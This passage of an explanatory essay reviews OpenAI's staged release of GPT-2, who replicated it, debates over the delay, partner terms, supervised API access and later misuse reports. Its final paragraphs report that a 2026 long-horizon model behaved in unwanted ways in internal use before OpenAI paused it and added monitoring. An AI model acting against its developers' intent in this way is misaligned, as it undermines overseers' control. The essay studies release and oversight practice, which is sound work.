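OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, made the Middlebury experiment easier to repeat because researchers could steer it with prompts, without fine-tuning it first. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury centre found it significantly better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as an online service and kept the weights. McGuffie and Newhouse considered the service's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of the model that lacked them. Like the GPT-2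 study, theirs was a demonstration and didn't show extremists using the model.

Evidence of real misuse came later. In 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on accounts it had banned from ChatGPT and its other services. The reports from 2025 and 2026 include examples of all four kinds of misuse that OpenAI had listed in February 2019.

- Spam and phishing: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing.
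- Faked social media posts: an earlier report with the same title, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) from June, includes a case of comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.
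- Impersonation: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams, in which criminals pretend to be interested in a relationship to get money.
- Misleading news articles: an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

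These cases involved ChatGPT, which is far more capable than GPT-2 and follows instructions without further fine-tuning. They show that OpenAI was right about what people would try to do with language models, but not that GPT-2 was good enough to do it or that releasing it sooner would have caused the same harm in 2019.

OpenAI had worried mainly about people producing deceptive text at scale, but text is often a small part of deceptive operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that the people behind these operations typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models.

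OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Much of the operation's activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Yet Bot Mutiny recounts that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material, though the exceptions included fake leaked documents. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) adds that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who seemed not to know they were working for Russians.

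Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators, who told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate. It is therefore easier to show that such groups use language models than how much influence they gain from them.

The growing number of known cases partly reflects better monitoring. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can examine what users ask for and ban their accounts. This has let OpenAI find organised groups linked to Russia, Iran and China, the kind of operators that its forum searches in 2019 were least likely to find. OpenAI cannot monitor the copies of GPT-2 on other people's computers in this way.

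## What the staged release taught about disclosing models

OpenAI's delay could last only until someone else published an equally good model, which depended on students, university groups and companies that OpenAI did not control. Their behaviour is the best evidence of whether one laboratory can slow the spread of a model, but it comes from a single release, and the outcome might have been different for another model.

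### Who copied GPT-2, and who held back

Shevlane estimates that reproducing the largest GPT-2 took $25,000 to $50,000 of rented computing. Most hobbyists could not afford this, but many laboratories could, and so could students with a sponsor. Google sponsored researchers by giving them free use of its AI chips. One student who used them told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers showing what the chips could do.

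The team behind the news-writing model Grover built it partly because OpenAI had offered so little access to GPT-2. According to lead author Rowan Zellers, OpenAI offered a demo of the second or third largest model, without the weights or any way to change the sampling method. The team worked on Grover from April to late May 2019. It published the smaller models, the training code and the detectors, but shared the largest generator only with researchers who emailed Zellers, after he had looked up their names online. He thought the detectors were enough protection, but worried that publishing everything at once might "rub people the wrong way". The largest Grover became public in September.

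In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of Google's computing. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, soon called him and described how Russia had spread disinformation when it annexed Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

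Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but argued that later systems could be far more dangerous, and that laboratories would be less likely to rush them out if it was already normal to take time over a release. This persuaded Leahy immediately, and he kept his copy of GPT-2 private. The copy turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's model, so the main value of withholding it was the example it set.

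Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, did publish their copy of the largest GPT-2, on 22 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that nobody had publicly released a model of that size. On most tests the copy was slightly worse than the original but better than the 774 million parameter version. The students had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access, and nobody replied when they emailed its authors for technical advice. They used $500,000 worth of free computing to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

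In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that lets users choose a style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to propagandists, and CTRL was easier to control. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and said this drew on values from across society. But Shevlane found that Salesforce had spoken only to the Partnership's staff, who gave it a list of questions and made no recommendation. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

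Other companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which makes language software, thought it would be unfair to publish a large model first after borrowing so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, considered the danger exaggerated but deferred to colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Shevlane argues that companies can coordinate more easily than universities because they have managers who can block a publication and staff whose job is to consider its consequences.

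By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that malicious users could get a model comparable to the largest GPT-2 after about 4 to 7 months. By that estimate, the last months of OpenAI's nine-month schedule provided little protection.

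### Was the delay futile?

Many researchers expected copies of the model to make the staged release pointless. One professor at New York University predicted that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Nobody published a comparable copy for six months, partly because some people who could have done so chose not to.

A delay does less to stop a wealthy attacker, who can train a model privately. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the researcher Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, worked out roughly what this would cost. He assumed that the job needed ten rented servers, each with eight graphics processors, for a month. At $7.34 an hour per server, that comes to

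10 × $7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ $53,000

Trial and error might double the cost to about $100,000. A government trying to influence a foreign election could easily pay that, but many small organisations that might help defend against such interference could not. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills and resources.

Howard still welcomed the few months of warning. In computer security, people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details. An attack that exploits a flaw before anyone can prepare is called a zero-day, and Howard didn't want to promote "a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI". But he also made the case for release, because withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding of what it could do. Since publishing it would also bring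 misuse sooner, he ended undecided.

### Was the warning publicity?

OpenAI gave some journalists access to GPT-2 before most researchers had it, and it was raising money at the time. Critics accused it of using claims of danger to advertise its work. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly avoid this suspicion, because saying it has built something newly dangerous implies that it has built something new. Many researchers saw GPT-2 as a larger version of existing models and resented the attention it got. Howard agreed that the method wasn't new, but thought that demonstrating what such a model could do was important in itself.

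A company can give a sound warning and also enjoy the attention, so the charge doesn't settle whether the delay was right. But the publicity also worked against the delay. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a "myth", which made copying it more attractive to him. A quieter announcement might have delayed copying for longer, but it would also have done less to warn the public.

### Did secrecy hurt the defence?

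Zellers thought withholding the model was the biggest danger, because it would leave researchers unprepared when attackers built their own. This argument is strongest for research that needs the weights, such as changing how the model picks words or studying what happens inside it. It is weaker for detection research, much of which can be done with published samples.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a defence either. One researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology wouldn't have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Even a good detector helps only if websites pay to run it and users accept it. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, said that AI researchers could help with detection but knew little about how propagandists might use the model to topple a government. OpenAI also wanted advice from disinformation experts.

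Even so, four outside partners were few for a question this broad. OpenAI's Cameron recalled a colleague warning in April 2019 that the company was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. The restrictions also backfired to some extent, because the Grover team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. Wider supervised access might have produced more research and fewer copies.

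### Should the laboratory decide at all?

When they released CTRL, Salesforce researchers argued that a model's effects depend largely on the people who adapt it, so regulation shouldn't focus on its makers. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, while fine-tuning the older model BERT for a particular task cost about $3. Their figure for GPT-2 was several times Shevlane's figure for reproducing it.

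Robin drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of numbers. If training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, few groups can build the model but almost anyone can alter it afterwards, so the maker's main chance to influence how people use it comes just before release. This reading is more convincing for downloadable models, although the maker has that influence only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

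The argument that caution should become normal persuaded Leahy. It also helps explain why OpenAI completed its release schedule in November as a "test case". Cameron acknowledged that similar models, already public by then, had contributed to the decision to release the last GPT-2 model.

But a norm of caution also has drawbacks. If laboratories raise the alarm over systems that turn out to be fairly harmless, people may ignore later warnings. One AI researcher compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt with the public's trust. Some evidence suggests that habits changed. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft didn't share the weights of a 17 billion parameter model. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concerns about the risks of generated text. But Shevlane couldn't interview the researchers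 involved, and companies also have commercial reasons to withhold large models.

### Three recommendations to other laboratories

OpenAI's experience led Solaiman and colleagues to make three recommendations.

OpenAI had found it difficult to weigh benefits and harms before publication. Solaiman and colleagues called for principled frameworks for making such decisions, and for researchers from several disciplines to examine any system likely to affect people outside AI. They didn't propose a framework. OpenAI had begun working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI in June 2019, but that work was still unpublished.

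Solaiman and colleagues recommended building infrastructure for sharing risk analysis. OpenAI had to negotiate with each partner separately. They suggested that researchers might instead pass one check to get access to several models, as happens with some genetic data. They also wanted arrangements that didn't disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

Sharing a model with more researchers also makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent with four partners (1 − 0.98⁴) and 64 percent with 50. A system that gives many researchers copies of the weights therefore needs much better security than one with four partners.

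**Laboratories should build channels to communicate with one another.** Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon others would publish something similar. Later, it couldn't find out how most attempts to copy the model were going. Conversations with other groups involve confidential work, and OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact. Neither the Grover team nor Salesforce contacted OpenAI's policy team before their first releases. The unanswered email from the Brown students suggests that OpenAI also needed a better way to receive messages.

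The events of 2019 support this last recommendation more directly than the others. A delay works only if other groups know about it and have a reason to respect it, and the call to Leahy shows that a conversation can at least give them a reason.

### What outside researchers had to accept

OpenAI published a summary of the agreement it had drawn up for sharing the unreleased models. Its main terms were these:

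- **Use:** Partners could use the model only for approved research. They couldn't use it commercially or pass it to anyone else.
- **Reporting:** They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit a written report at the end.
- **Publication:** They had to give OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
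- **Liability:** OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited.
- **Termination:** Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

Some control was reasonable, because a partner could have leaked the weights, and a paper on misuse could have included instructions for an attack. OpenAI could also refuse publication only on safety grounds, so it had no formal right to block a paper just because it was embarrassing.

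OpenAI's partnership terms left partners less independent than outside researchers normally are. OpenAI chose the partners, approved their projects and judged whether their findings were safe to publish. The summary of the terms mentions no outside referee for disagreements. Results showing that the model was dangerous were the most likely to raise a safety objection, and also the most relevant to whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI's right to end the agreement could make a partner reluctant to offend it mid-project, and unlimited liability might discourage a university from signing.

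Partners published unwelcome findings, including evidence that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, so the agreement didn't keep all bad news from the public. But readers can't know whether the agreement affected which questions partners asked. The results would have been easier to trust if an independent referee had ruled on safety objections. Some partners may also have worked under different conditions, since OpenAI negotiated terms individually and gave some of them an interface to the model.

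### From staged release to supervised access

The Partnership on AI later published the questions its staff had given Salesforce. For one of them, researchers imagine regretting the publication a year later and explain what went wrong. Such questions can expose a risk the researchers had overlooked, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable, which was the difficulty behind the first recommendation.

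OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, offering it from June 2020 through a paid online interface so that it could monitor use, vet developers and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Researchers could study the model without holding a copy that might leak. Robin described the idea as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Cameron recalled that the interface began as an internal research tool before staff realised it might make a good product.

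In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues worried that somebody would build a public interface for producing text at scale, which would help unskilled people misuse language models. OpenAI later built one itself but supervised its use. Supervision works only while users can't download an equally good model. Training GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and in February 2022, about two years after GPT-3 was trained, Shevlane reported that no open version had yet appeared. The high cost of training delayed open versions of GPT-3 for much longer than voluntary restraint delayed those of GPT-2.

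OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its staff had worried about surveillance, but Robin told Shevlane that they hadn't paid much attention to CLIP's use in steering programs that generate pictures. They learned how important this use was by watching what people did with the model. CLIP is a clearer example than GPT-2 of a laboratory learning something unexpected from an early release.

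In 2023, Solaiman published a scale of release options that runs from fully closed to fully open, with staged release as one of the steps in between. Solaiman's later work treats access separately from release, since people may be unable to use a formally public model, for instance if they lack the computers to run it.

### Was OpenAI too cautious?

Clark (2024), who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, looks back on the decision in *Import AI 375* and argues that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. GPT-2 fits this description because the misuse that OpenAI predicted became well documented only with much later models. The cost of copying GPT-2 also fell quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a GPT-2-class model at about $20.

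Clark's main lesson was to be wary of using uncertain forecasts to justify government measures such as licences for AI development, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported the February 2019 post's call for governments to monitor AI's abilities and effects. His objection applies less to a laboratory's delay, which ends when the laboratory publishes the model.

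A sharper dispute followed in March 2025, when OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, gave GPT-2 as an example of treating the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what appears to be an earlier wording, which called the caution "disproportionate". OpenAI explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in a sudden leap, which laboratories would have had to practise for in advance. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and learning from their use.

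Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the release had "foreshadowed" iterative deployment because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He denied that this approach had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also feared that, under the new account, people who raised concerns would have to prove an imminent danger before a company would slow down.

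The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI was practising for more powerful systems, but its staff's reason for doing so, that publication habits change slowly, holds even if progress is gradual. But his claim that the release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current approach goes too far. In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again, and it could never withdraw the models it released the way it can withdraw an online service.

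*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* defends the delay on the grounds that nobody knew in advance that GPT-2 would prove harmless. That is fair, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. But gradual release has limits as a way of learning. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told Nolan that it works best when each new system differs only slightly from the last. GPT-2's parameter count at least doubled with every release, and the earlier models didn't show how much harder the later ones' text would be to detect.

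A July 2026 decision resembles the 2019 staged release but involved stronger controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group inside the company, where it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. The company paused access, designed new tests, improved the model's training and began monitoring its whole course of action before restoring limited access.

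As with GPT-2, OpenAI started with limited exposure and used what it learned to decide on the next step. But the problem in 2026 was the model's own actions, rather than the public misuse OpenAI had watched for in 2019. OpenAI also found specific failures to fix, whereas it had found little misuse of GPT-2. And because the model was still on OpenAI's computers, the company could withdraw it from everyone using it.
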